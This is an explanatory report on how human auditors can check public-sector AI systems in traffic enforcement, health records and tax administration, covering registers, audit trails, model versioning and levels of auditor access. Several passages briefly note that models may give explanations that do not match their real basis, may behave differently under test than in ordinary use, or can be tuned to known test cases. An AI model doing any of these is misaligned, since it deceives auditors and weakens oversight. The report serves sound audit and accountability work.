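# Human auditing of AI systems in traffic, health records and public finance

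## What these systems do and what an audit must show

Public bodies use artificial intelligence for many ordinary administrative tasks, such as spotting driving offences, timing traffic lights, writing up medical appointments and choosing which tax returns or benefit claims to check. US federal agencies alone reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact" (cited in Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). An auditor examines whether such a system does what it should, using evidence that others could check, and must be independent of the people who run it. How far this is possible depends first on the kind of system being audited.

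### One example from each sector

In Queensland, Australia, roadside cameras photograph passing drivers, and image-recognition software flags photographs that may show someone holding a phone or wearing no seatbelt. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), an employee of the outside company that owns and manages the system checks each flagged photograph. Two people at the state revenue office then review the remaining photographs before the office decides whether to issue a fine. The iTnews article *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* names Acusensus as the cameras' developer. The state's transport department holds the contract.

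Queensland's health department has been trialling a "medical scribing" tool that turns a conversation between a clinician and a patient into a written account. The audit office's short entry on the trial does not name a supplier. Clinicians using such tools are supposed to correct the draft before it enters the record, where other clinicians will later rely on it. Other health software uses the stored record to estimate the probability of an event, such as a patient developing a serious infection, and a nurse or doctor then decides what to do.

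The tax example comes from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose watchdog is the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes a model the IRS runs on the returns of companies with assets between $10 million and $250 million. The model estimates the value of each line of a return from its relation to the other lines, compares the estimate with what the company reported, and turns the differences into a risk score. IRS employees review the model's output without seeing the scores and pass high-risk returns to examiners. An outside contractor helped build the model under two contracts worth $3.9 million.

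A statistical formula dating from 1969 scores individual taxpayers' returns to help select which ones to examine. It is one of several selection routes and accounted for about 29 percent of the field examinations closed in 2023. For each return the formula has picked, a newer AI model suggests the three issues most worth an examiner's time. A model that would pick the individual returns themselves was still a pilot in May 2025. An auditor who checked only the model that suggests issues would therefore not have tested how returns were selected.

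### What an auditor can inspect

Technical differences between AI systems matter because they determine what there is for an auditor to examine. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classifies government systems by consequences of this kind.

A person wrote the rules in a rule-based program, so an auditor can read them and compare them with the statute. The UK's National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, wrote in an article from around 2021 that its staff were used to auditing such algorithms because their basis is usually transparent. But reading the rules is not enough. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months. The rule doesn't mention sex, yet it may exclude women who took maternity leave. An auditor finds this by running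 the rule on real applicants' data.

A machine-learned model derives its rules from data, and in some models experts can read those rules. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect using logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability. An expert can see the weight on each factor and ask whether that factor belongs in the formula. A deep neural network, the usual technology for recognising images, relies on so many numbers that even experts cannot usefully read its logic. An auditor therefore has to test its behaviour by submitting cases with known answers, counting the mistakes and checking whom they affect.

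Large language models, the technology behind chatbots and many note-drafting tools, are even harder to audit. An outside company trains the model on a large body of text to predict the next word, and the public body adapts the result to its own task, so the agency and its auditor may never have seen the training data. New York City built a chatbot on such models to advise business owners, and it wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Only tests on the city's own rules, not a supplier's general benchmark scores, could have caught this error. These models will also produce a fluent explanation of their own output on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the explanation need not match the real basis of the output, so an auditor can't accept it as evidence. And since the same question may get a different answer each time, testing each case once is not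 enough.

An "agent" is a language model that can use tools and carry out a series of steps by itself. An auditor needs a log of those steps as well as the final answer.

The discussion above covers what an auditor could inspect with full access. A statistician who has a regression formula can easily read it, but TIGTA's public report redacts large parts of its explanation of how the tax models work.

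### Audit, oversight, testing and monitoring

Human oversight is the work of people who watch a system in use and can change or stop its decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes this monitoring and intervention as usually done by experts in the subject or people trained in how AI fails. The two revenue officials in Queensland do this work as human reviewers, approving or rejecting individual outputs before they take effect. An audit examines whether their reviews catch errors.

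Whoever runs the system is responsible for both testing it before launch and monitoring it routinely afterwards. Tests show how the system performed on old cases or in a pilot. Monitoring detects drift, a change in accuracy caused by changes in the people, data or law around the system. Neither can replace the other. The IRS piloted its individual models with random samples and control groups, and tested models on past examination results, but TIGTA found that it did all of this before launch and lacked an adequate process for measuring performance afterwards.

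People use the word "audit" loosely, and the label can mislead. Queensland's transport department runs weekly "audits" that compare the software's results with human assessments. This is sensible, but it is monitoring because the department is checking its own system. Researchers also use the word loosely. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) counts forensic laboratories' studies of software they intend to use as audits.

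### Counting errors

Suppose a camera photographs 10,000 drivers, of whom 100 are holding a phone. The numbers are invented.

| | Holding a phone | Not holding a phone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the photo | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 99 are false positives, cases the system flags and should not have. The 10 are false negatives, cases it should have flagged and did not. The software is right about 98.9 percent of the photographs, and more than half of the drivers it flags have done nothing wrong. Both statements are true, which is why a single "accuracy" figure is close to worthless when offences are rare. (Software that never flagged anybody would score 99 percent.)

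The columns of the table depend on ground truth, the correct answer for each case, established independently of the system. Several people who do not know what the software did can look at a photograph and agree on the answer. Ground truth is harder to establish for tax. The IRS relies on the "no-change rate", the share of examinations that leave the tax bill as it was, which corresponds roughly to the 99 out of 189 above. This rate is only a rough guide because examiners miss things, and it does not cover returns that nobody examined. Finding false negatives requires looking at cases the system passed over. The IRS has begun to do this for large partnerships by reviewing a sample of returns that its model rated as free of risk.

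Auditors also have to weigh the two kinds of error against the system's purpose. In pilot tests, the model for selecting individual returns brought in more tax per hour of examination, but it also produced more examinations that led to no change. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight to give the trouble caused to compliant taxpayers, which can't be determined from a table of results.

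### Auditing the process or the outcome

A process audit examines whether an organisation has suitable policies, records and controls and follows them, while an outcome audit examines how often the system gets cases wrong, and for whom. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the UK data protection regulator's audits as evaluations of an organisation's procedures, processes, records and activities, which fits the first kind. The Queensland Audit Office likewise looked at governance, risk assessment and controls, and criticised the transport department for not making a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras. Its report gives the number of photographs that passed each stage of review, but not the number of fines that were wrong.

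Forensic science provides the clearest example of how an organisation can follow a required process without achieving its purpose. American crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, and a 2020 standard sets out how they should validate that software before using it in casework. Jin and colleagues reviewed five published validation reports and judged that all of them could pass as compliant. The standard was meant to make laboratories find where the software fails and limit its use accordingly, but the reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. This was possible because the standard required laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they could do with little or no testing. One federal court had nevertheless counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results. This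 is called "audit washing", where an audit gives a system credibility it has not earned. Five reports are a small sample, and the judgement that they complied is the researchers' own, but requirements worded this loosely could be met in the same way in fields other than DNA analysis.

Process audits are still useful. The Queensland auditors found that the transport department had no central record of its AI systems, which they could not have learned by counting errors in any one system. Caputo offers a more principled defence, arguing that a court can't tell whether a model of air pollution uses the right parameters, but can tell whether the agency validated, tested and monitored the model. He would therefore have courts check the procedure and leave technical auditors to check the behaviour. This division works only if the technical auditors do check the behaviour. *Applied and Filtered*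 (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends that regulators require evaluation against meaningful outcomes where the system is in use, and not rely solely on predefined procedures.

Outcome audits depend on outcome data, which an agency may not have. TIGTA tried to determine whether the IRS models selected returns effectively. It could not do so for the corporate model because the responsible division had no specific data on the results of examining the returns the model picked.

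### Five tests of a meaningful audit

For an audit to be of use to a driver with a wrongful fine, the auditor must be able to:

1. find the system;
2. obtain its records;
3. estimate its errors and whom they hit;
4. test the checks on it;
5. get faults corrected.

Other accounts of auditing are similar. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) sets out seven stages, starting with establishing that there is an AI system and ending with auditors taking their results to an audience that can bring about change.

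Auditors first need to know which systems exist. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in its inventory, of which 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research. An outsider using the public list would therefore see fewer than half, and GAO found that the internal inventory was also incomplete. Auditors then need records, because without them they can only guess at a system's error rate. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats auditability as a property of both the system and the organisation around it, which implies that someone has to build it in beforehand.

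An auditor has to assess the software's errors and the human checks together. If reviewers reject the photographs of all 99 innocent drivers in the table, the software's mistakes waste only staff time. If they approve whatever reaches them, more than half of the fines are wrong, even though the software's error rate is the same. Likewise, a reviewer who approves everything without looking has the same approval rate as a careful reviewer whose software made no mistakes, so an auditor who doesn't know the software's errors can't tell the two apart.

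Problems in a system get corrected only if somebody has to answer for it. *Data Patching* (2026) says that accountability requires, among other conditions, an actor, such as a developer, vendor or agency, who can explain or respond to a problem. It also notes that findings may no longer apply once a system has been updated. If an agency takes two years to act, the audit may describe software it no longer uses. If it never acts, the citizen is no better off, but the agency can still say that its system has been audited.

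Work that falls short of this demanding standard can still be useful. Outsiders without access to records can sometimes gather data on a system's behaviour from the people it affects, and embarrass an agency into investigating further. But they can't show how many errors there were, or that the errors have stopped.

### Can people do this at all?

Pessimists point to the speed, number and opacity of AI systems. A handful of auditors must cover thousands of systems, some of which process more cases in a day than a person could read in a career, and suppliers can change the systems between audits. Caputo writes that in the most advanced models, the reasons for a decision exist, "if anywhere, in activation patterns that humans are presently unable to interpret". *Humanwashing* (2026) takes up the objection of Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, that the usual reassurance that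 a human remains in charge rests on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but this does not ensure that people are able to provide it.

The opposing case compares software with the human decisions it replaces. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that those decisions are frequently opaque to outsiders and perhaps to the deciders themselves, who may not know that they have discriminated. It mainly argues that discrimination will be, or can be made, easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. Caputo, whose words also support the pessimists, argues that the law already requires officials to give their true reasons but has limited effect because nobody can see into their reasoning. The tax office provides some evidence for this. IRS managers told TIGTA that before the agency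 automated the choice of issues to examine on individual returns, different employees given the same pool of returns came to different results. An auditor can rerun a fixed model on the same returns, or on altered ones, as often as necessary, which is impossible with a civil servant.

The two camps disagree less than it seems about how these systems work. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* concedes that reading the code does not reveal what an algorithm will do, but is optimistic about what experiments and records can show. It also warns that without proper safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. An official will forget within a few months why she picked a particular tax return, whatever the law requires. The inputs, model version and output can last for years if someone stores them, but someone outside the agency also needs the right to see them.

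## Finding out which AI systems a government uses

An auditor can start with the government's own lists. Several governments now publish an AI register, a list of the AI systems their public bodies use, and an agency may also keep a fuller internal inventory. Agencies write these lists themselves, so an auditor has to check them against other evidence.

### Building the list

To check a government's inventory of AI systems, an auditor picks entries and looks for the systems they describe, which exposes outdated or inaccurate entries. The auditor then takes systems discovered elsewhere and looks for them in the inventory, which exposes omissions. GAO did both at the IRS. Its staff tested the inventory for empty fields and inconsistent dates, searched other documents for AI tools that might be missing, and interviewed the officials responsible for those tools.

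| Where to look | What an auditor can find there | What an auditor will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Systems the agency is willing to publish | Sensitive systems, and any the agency has overlooked |
| Internal inventory | Sensitive and experimental systems as well | Tools whose owners don't know they must report them |
| Contracts and payments | Suppliers, costs and purchased systems | In-house systems, free tools, and AI the contract doesn't mention |
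| Staff interviews | Tools people use in practice | Anything staff don't recognise as AI or prefer not to mention |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Documents the agency had not published | Exempt documents, and systems nobody knew to ask about |

Contracts look like the most reliable of these sources, since someone had to sign them, but IRS procurement officials told GAO that a keyword search might fail because contracts describe the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. Thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. An official who had tried such searches thought they were feasible, and GAO noted that the IRS already owned contract-management software with an AI search function.

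### Asking every agency

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, sent a questionnaire about their AI systems to 70 government organisations, chosen for their impact on citizens and businesses, and interviewed 11 of them. All 70 replied. They listed 433 AI systems, according to the full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments still under way and 141 had ended. The status of the other five was unknown.

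Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5 percent, appeared in the national Algorithm Register. That percentage is a slightly harsh measure of the register, since the rules did not require an entry for every system and a third of the systems had ended. But even if all 22 were among the 120 in use, the register would have covered fewer than one in five of those.

The organisations also knew little about their own systems. Of the 287 in use or under trial, they said they had weighed the risks of 132. They had not done so for 81 and didn't know about the other 74, so they could not show that they had weighed the risks of 54 percent of the systems. Some explained that their experiments were at too early a stage. That explanation doesn't apply to the 120 systems already in use. For 42 of those, the organisations could not say whether the system performed as expected.

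The answers also show that an auditor who searched only contracts would have missed 40 percent of the systems, because the organisations had built 115 of the 287 entirely in-house. However, the Court of Audit did not check the answers, and it excluded military and national-security systems from the questionnaire.

The register has grown quickly since then. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026, with 513 organisations affiliated. These totals cannot be compared with the 433, because the register also covers municipalities and algorithms that are not AI. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions by June 2026, while Maastricht had joined but published none.

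Dutch central government has also been catching up, though unevenly. In August 2025 it acknowledged that it still had work to do, and said ministries had agreed to register at least all their high-risk AI by the end of that year. In a letter to parliament that June, the finance ministry reported that customs had published all 48 of its algorithms that affect people or organisations. The tax authority had identified 84 and published 35 descriptions, after merging some. The benefits service had published five and put off much of the work until 2026, partly because it lacked staff. A new count would be needed to establish what share of the systems in use the register now covers.

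### Checking the tax agency's inventory

GAO's March 2026 review went further than the Dutch questionnaire because its auditors looked for what the IRS had left out. The IRS inventory of June 2025 listed 126 active uses, up from 10 in August 2022. Of these, 65 were exempt from public reporting. The agency had marked 46 of them as sensitive, 10 as research and nine as both. It could have published the other 61, but only 25 of those appeared in the list that its parent department, the Treasury, released in January 2026. IRS officials said that the Treasury or the people responsible for the tools had withheld some of the others.

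The AI tools missing from the internal inventory included several contracted ones that the IRS's criminal investigators used to gather online information for building cases. Officials responsible for missing tools told GAO that they knew about the agency's AI rules but not that these covered contracted AI. The investigators also said they might have left tools out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven tools to the inventory. In another case, the IRS had hired a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials hadn't known that it used AI to do this.

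Other systems were added to the inventory late. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool to identify employees and other users who might threaten its systems, but it did not list the tool until June 2025.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one system. A tool first built to select tax returns for research now also helps two other parts of the agency choose returns to examine for suspected non-compliance. The IRS put all three uses in a single entry because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. GAO has the better argument, at least for an audit, because a low error rate among one group of taxpayers is weak evidence about the error rate among another.

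After staff cuts in 2025, the IRS suspended its quality reviews of the inventory and began accepting entries that gave only a tool's name, its contacts and the responsible unit. Officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. This is sensible if someone later fills the gaps, since an auditor can start asking questions with just a name and a contact. GAO found 62 entries with at least one defect. The IRS accepted GAO's recommendations, and a new policy in February 2026 specified when the rules cover outside suppliers and law-enforcement tools.

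### What published entries leave out

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. A reader can't tell whether the others have no AI or have not reported it. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry and found that 86 percent of the systems were for use by government employees, not the public.

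Internal systems can still have serious effects on outsiders. Canada's border agency uses a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods, drawing on 28 banks of personal information. Its register entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the matches, so an auditor can't tell from it whether a flag is a suggestion or triggers a compulsory check. Across the register, 24 percent of entries did not specify the data involved. Few described staff training, and many included nothing about errors or limitations. Das and colleagues studied the entries, not the systems, so the missing descriptions of training don't show that staff were untrained.

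They also looked for Chinook, software that Canada's immigration department uses in processing visa and permit applications, but could not find it under that name. The department may have left it out or listed it under another name. Either way, an applicant who looked up Chinook would find nothing.

Outsiders can compile their own lists. Das and colleagues cite a Western University list of 303 automated government tools in Canada. Only 4 percent of these tools had a publicly available government assessment. They also cite Joanna Redden, who used freedom-of-information requests to study how Canadian agencies use large datasets. Such work is slow because the documentation is scattered and agencies volunteer little information.

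The UK's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template and public collection of records launched in 2021. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion article from early 2025, counted only 47 records. By the time of *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, there were 125. The government had by then met its promise to publish records for all the relevant tools its departments had identified as of March 2025. The promise did not cover unidentified tools or the many public bodies attached to those departments.

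Procurement data suggest there is much more to find. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) puts UK public-sector AI procurement at more than 1,500 contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion. Comparing this figure with the 125 records doesn't show how many records are missing, since one system may involve several contracts and the public sector extends well beyond central departments. But auditors can use each contract to identify a supplier and a buyer to question.

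A good record can show auditors what to test. The British records revealed a tool that helps decide who qualifies for employment and support allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. According to Computer Weekly, the department says that an employee reviews each case, but admits in its own risk assessment that staff might simply accept the tool's suggestion.

### The incentive to rate a system low-risk

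Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must meet strict requirements. Limited-risk systems carry only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI, and the Act adds no further duties for minimal-risk systems. Whoever develops a system is generally responsible for classifying it, so an agency that builds its own can avoid a lot of work by choosing a lower category. The Netherlands Court of Audit warned of this incentive in 2024. The organisations it surveyed had rated 155 of their 287 current systems as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and could not classify the other 42. The court did not re-rate the systems, so its figures do not show how often agencies underrate them.

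Dutch ministries have since reported very different numbers of high-risk algorithms. The finance ministry said in 2025 that its tax, customs and benefits services had none. The education ministry had identified none, though its inventory was unfinished, and the defence ministry knew of none, though some of its units were still counting. The justice ministry reported that it and the asylum ministry had published three high-risk systems and had seven still to publish.

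The zeros may be correct, because a system can affect people without meeting the Act's definition of high risk, as the Dutch tax authority's 84 algorithms do. An auditor who asked that authority only for its high-risk systems would therefore have nothing to audit. It is better to choose systems by how they affect people, and to reassess the risk of a sample of those the agency calls low-risk, as the IRS does when it reviews some of the partnership returns that its model rated as free of risk.

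The definition of AI can also affect which systems an inventory includes. In 2023, US government guidance required agencies to list every regression model, however simple. The 2024 guidance removed that requirement, so a model could be dropped from the inventory even if its code had not changed.

### Supplier features and staff chatbots

Some AI enters an agency without anyone deciding to acquire it. One Dutch organisation told the Court of Audit that computer systems increasingly contain AI components, and that there was now a real chance of acquiring AI unknowingly. A supplier can add an AI feature through a routine update, which leaves no new contract or payment for an auditor to find. US rules also let agencies omit some common commercial products from their public lists. The White House budget office has told agencies to make suppliers disclose their use of AI where appropriate. This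 should help with new contracts if the suppliers answer fully.

Chatbots that staff use on their own initiative are even harder to trace. A caseworker can paste a claimant's letter into a free chatbot on her phone and copy the summary into the file. The Dutch count excluded such personal use. Logs from office computers might show visits to chatbot websites, but they don't cover private phones. Anonymous staff surveys can indicate how common the practice is, though not which cases it affected.

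### Secrecy in fraud detection

Tax agencies have a good reason to keep some details secret. If the IRS published the patterns its models detect, dishonest taxpayers could arrange their returns to avoid them. Criminal investigators similarly worry that a tool's name might tell a suspect where they are looking. *Designing transparency for government AI* lists cyber attacks as another risk of disclosure, and reports that the UK government is studying how to balance openness against that risk.

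This argument is strong for keeping a model's variables and thresholds secret but much weaker for keeping its existence secret. People already know that tax offices choose which returns to examine, and a fraudster gains little from learning that the offices use software to do it. The argument also doesn't explain why the public list omitted so many of the 61 AI uses that the IRS had marked as neither sensitive nor exempt.

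The usual reply to the case for secrecy is that auditors can see what the public cannot. GAO worked from the full internal inventory, included the sensitive uses in its totals, and published a separate list of only the non-sensitive ones. But even the internal inventory left out the criminal investigators' tools, so access to it did not reveal them. GAO suggested that officials list each sensitive tool briefly and in general terms in the main inventory and keep the details in a separate one. An auditor would then know that the tool exists and whom to ask about it, and the people it is meant to catch would not learn the details. If a secret system wrongly selects a taxpayer, the taxpayer still has no way of knowing that it was involved, and so depends on an auditor having chosen to examine it.

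## Getting the records and access an audit needs

Once auditors have found a system, they need to know what it did in particular cases. They rely on the audit trail, the stored record that lets someone reconstruct a past decision.

Suppose a woman claims a disability benefit and sends in a twelve-page letter from her doctor. A language model summarises the letter for a caseworker, who reads the summary and refuses the claim in March. Page nine of the letter says that the woman can't stand for more than ten minutes, which should have qualified her. An auditor investigating a case like this would need six records.

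| Record | In this case | What an auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The letter as the software received it, and anything else the model drew on | Whether page nine ever reached the model |
| Model version | The exact version, as well as the product's name | Whether a test today concerns the same software |
| Settings | The agency's standing instructions to the model, the length limit and how much its answers may vary | Whether the agency's own choices caused the omission |
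| Output | The full text of the summary | Whether the model left the sentence out |
| What the reviewer saw and did | What was on the caseworker's screen, whether she opened the letter, and what she decided | Whether the human check worked |
| Time | When each step took place | Which version and rules applied, and how long the caseworker spent |

Suppose the agency kept everything except the text of the summary, which the software displayed and then discarded. In September an auditor puts the letter through the software again, and the new summary mentions that the woman can't stand for long. The model may have left this out in March, or the March summary may have included it and the caseworker missed it. The agency should check its other summaries and reopen claims if the model was at fault, but look at training and workload if the caseworker was. The auditor can't tell which, and so can't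 say how many other claimants the same fault affected. The woman may still win an appeal, because her letter is on file.

Keeping full records has drawbacks. The agency has to hold medical letters securely for years, and a log of every caseworker's clicks can also be used to watch staff. Even where the law requires logging, somebody has to decide how long to keep the logs. They need to last until the deadline for complaints has passed and an auditor has arrived.

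### When the model has changed

The auditor's September test was also weak evidence because the supplier may have replaced the model that summarised the letter in March. Most public bodies that use a large language model don't hold a copy of it, but send text to the supplier's computers and get a reply. The supplier can put a new model behind the same product name and later switch the old one off, so the March model may no longer be available to anyone outside the company.

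Even if the model is the same, the agency may have rewritten the model's instructions or changed the documents it searches. The model's answers also vary from one run to the next, and an operator can reduce this variation but not always remove it.

An agency can prepare for this by asking the supplier for a fixed, dated version and recording its identifier, which works until the supplier retires that version. It can also run a model with downloadable parameters on its own computers and keep the files and the software needed to run them, though it then has to maintain them itself. Finally, it can put the same few hundred test letters through each new version before adopting it and save the results. Those results give a later auditor some evidence about a model that is no longer available, but none of these measures would recover the summary the caseworker read.

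### Asking the model for its reasons

The auditor could also ask the model why it left out the sentence. The model would probably give a plausible answer, but that answer would be new text, possibly from a different version, and a model normally has no memory of a run six months earlier. Even an explanation produced at the time might not match the real basis of the summary. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that people can manipulate some explanation methods to make a harmful decision look acceptable.

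An explanation does prove that the model produced those words in reply to that question. If the agency sent the words to the claimant as its reasons, they are also evidence of what the agency told her. An explanation can also give an auditor something to check. For example, if the explanation is that the letter never mentioned standing, the auditor can open page nine and see that this is false.

An experiment is better evidence of a cause. The auditor could move the sentence from page nine to page one, change nothing else, and run each version of the letter fifty times. If the summaries mention standing far more often when the sentence comes first, its position affects the summaries, at least for this letter and this model. Casper and colleagues caution that methods that infer causes from altered inputs are often misleading, so the auditor should repeat the test on many letters before drawing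 a general conclusion.

Explanations of simpler models can be exact. For example, an expert can calculate how much each factor added to a family's score in Allegheny County's child-welfare formula, but the calculation doesn't show whether the information about the family was correct.

### Missing and faulty records at the IRS

Agencies sometimes check their AI systems but keep no record of the checks. Bracken reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) that TIGTA examined the documentation for five high-impact uses of AI at the IRS and found no testing documents for four of them. For the fifth, the IRS had documented many testing procedures. Managers said that staff had checked the data's quality and fitness for purpose, but that documenting or standardising the checks had not been a priority.

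An auditor can't repeat a test without knowing what data it used, what counted as a pass and what the result was. The managers may well be right about the checks, but without those details an auditor can only take their word for it. Five cases are too few to show how common the problem is across the agency. The IRS agreed to standardise and document its data checks, and told TIGTA that it had already done so.

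Records can also be wrong. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) examines an online service for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. Its chatbot gives pre-programmed answers, without generative AI, and can transfer people to a live chat with an employee. The service's statistical reports gave the average number of chats each employee was handling at once in each hour, and listed 603 for one employee.

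The IRS chat system allowed an employee only three chats at a time, but of more than 16,000 records that suggested overlapping chats, 193 showed between 4 and 603 at once. IRS managers agreed that this was impossible. The agency's technical staff thought that employees might be leaving finished chats open, which would inflate the figures until the system closed the chats after four hours. The IRS asked the supplier in July 2025 to find the cause, and the search was still under way in December.

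Because the statistics were faulty, the auditors needed transcripts to find out whether employees were handling several chats at once. They chose 40 employees whose records showed believable averages, between 1.2 and 3.88 chats at once, and found that 24 of them (60 percent) had handled several chats together. Twelve of the 24 had done so while at least one of the chats was with a taxpayer who had proved their identity and could discuss their own account, which creates a risk of sending one person's tax details to another. Managers had thought that employees took such chats one at a time. The 60 percent figure doesn't apply to all employees, because the auditors picked these 40 from records that already pointed to overlaps.

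Other figures from the same system were also inconsistent. Employees were supposed to give each finished chat one outcome code, but the reports for 2023 and 2024 showed 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats. Managers knew about the mismatch but had not investigated it. TIGTA found that employees were closing some chats without a code and giving others several, so it could not determine how many taxpayers had left without an answer. The supplier had also set the system to provide only 18 months of report data, so when the audit began in August 2024, the figures for January 2023 were no longer available.

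### Four levels of access

Records show what a system did. An auditor needs access to the system itself to learn how it would treat other cases, and auditors get very different levels of access.

| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | What the system is for, who is responsible for it, and what tests the agency or supplier reports | Whether the documents are accurate |
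| Black-box access: submitting cases and seeing the outputs | How the current version treats those cases, and whether changing one fact changes the result | What happened to real people, what staff did with the outputs, and failures that nobody thought to test for |
| Data and logs | How often past decisions were wrong and for whom, if the auditor can establish the right answers | How the system would treat cases unlike the past ones |
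| The model itself | Which hidden failures a search of its internal calculations can expose | Whether the real inputs were accurate, and what staff did with the outputs |

TIGTA's test of the tax chatbot shows how much auditors can find with black-box access. They typed 53 terms into its search box, and for 44 of them the chatbot either did not recognise the term or gave an inadequate answer. "Debit Card" was one of the terms it did not recognise, and some entries brought up computer code. The auditors also followed 206 routes through the chatbot's menus and found responses that needed improvement in 29, including broken links. They could not tell from these tests how many taxpayers had run into the same problems. The chatbot asked users whether its information had been helpful, but the IRS did not collect or review their replies.

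Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A limited number of tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. The auditor can't separately examine parts of a system, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Auditors with access to the model itself can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause an error, instead of guessing. They can also examine what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Instead of only trying examples, as they would with black-box access, auditors with full access can check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If the calculations don't,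 that is stronger evidence than examples alone that the chatbot won't pander to either group. These methods are imperfect, and researchers are still developing them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works for any kind of model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. But the paper goes too far in treating black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A system may behave differently under test than in ordinary use, and a supplier's test account may not run the version that caseworkers use.

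How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to find out. The case for full access is strongest where a single rare failure could be disastrous, or where people are trying to fool the system, as tax evaders may. To estimate what share of traffic fines are wrong, an auditor would learn more from a random sample of real photographs, with the right answers established independently, than from the model's parameters. For many public systems, complete logs would therefore be more useful than the model.

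### What suppliers tell their customers

Many public bodies that buy AI don't get far beyond the first row of the table. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the forms that suppliers fill in for the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations in the US. Each form, called a FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions about a product, including how the supplier trained it and how well it performs. The researchers scored 39 completed forms from 1 to 3 for how much information they contained, and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

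Suppliers were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data because they disclosed little or nothing. One supplier wrote only that it had collected the data "with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Another supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is hard to interpret without knowing the test questions. None of the reported tests used publicly available data that would let someone else repeat them. One supplier said it updated its product "frequently", which wouldn't help an auditor who needs to know which version was running on a particular day.

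The way governments use the forms partly explains these answers. The coalition publishes many of them in a registry where potential customers browse for products, so suppliers tend to treat the forms as advertising. Some buyers don't mind. A city finance specialist told the researchers, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works." The coalition's review mainly checks that the forms are complete, not that the answers are accurate. The study examined voluntary answers that suppliers expected competitors to read, so it doesn't show whether suppliers would tell an auditor more in confidence.

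Some suppliers also can't answer an auditor's questions. Many build their products on a language model from a larger company and have never seen its training data or internal workings. An auditor's question may therefore have to go from the agency to its supplier and then to the larger company, which has no contract with the agency.

Public bodies have long bought systems they know little about. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic information about their own systems, such as what data had been used to train them. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2021 that ministries which had outsourced algorithms knew little about them and assumed that the supplier had everything under control. Irrgang (2021), in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands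 Court of Audit*, said that algorithms and data from outside suppliers are harder to monitor and control. A ministry that relies on its supplier in this way can do little more than forward an auditor's questions to the supplier.

### Contract terms and suppliers' objections

An agency has the most power to demand access before it signs the contract. To avoid the problems described above, it would need terms like these:

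- The agency receives complete logs in a format that other software can read, and can keep them for as long as appeals and audits require.
- Independent auditors may test the system with cases of their own choosing, which the supplier hasn't seen in advance.
- The supplier announces every update, records the model version in each log entry, and keeps old versions available for a stated period.
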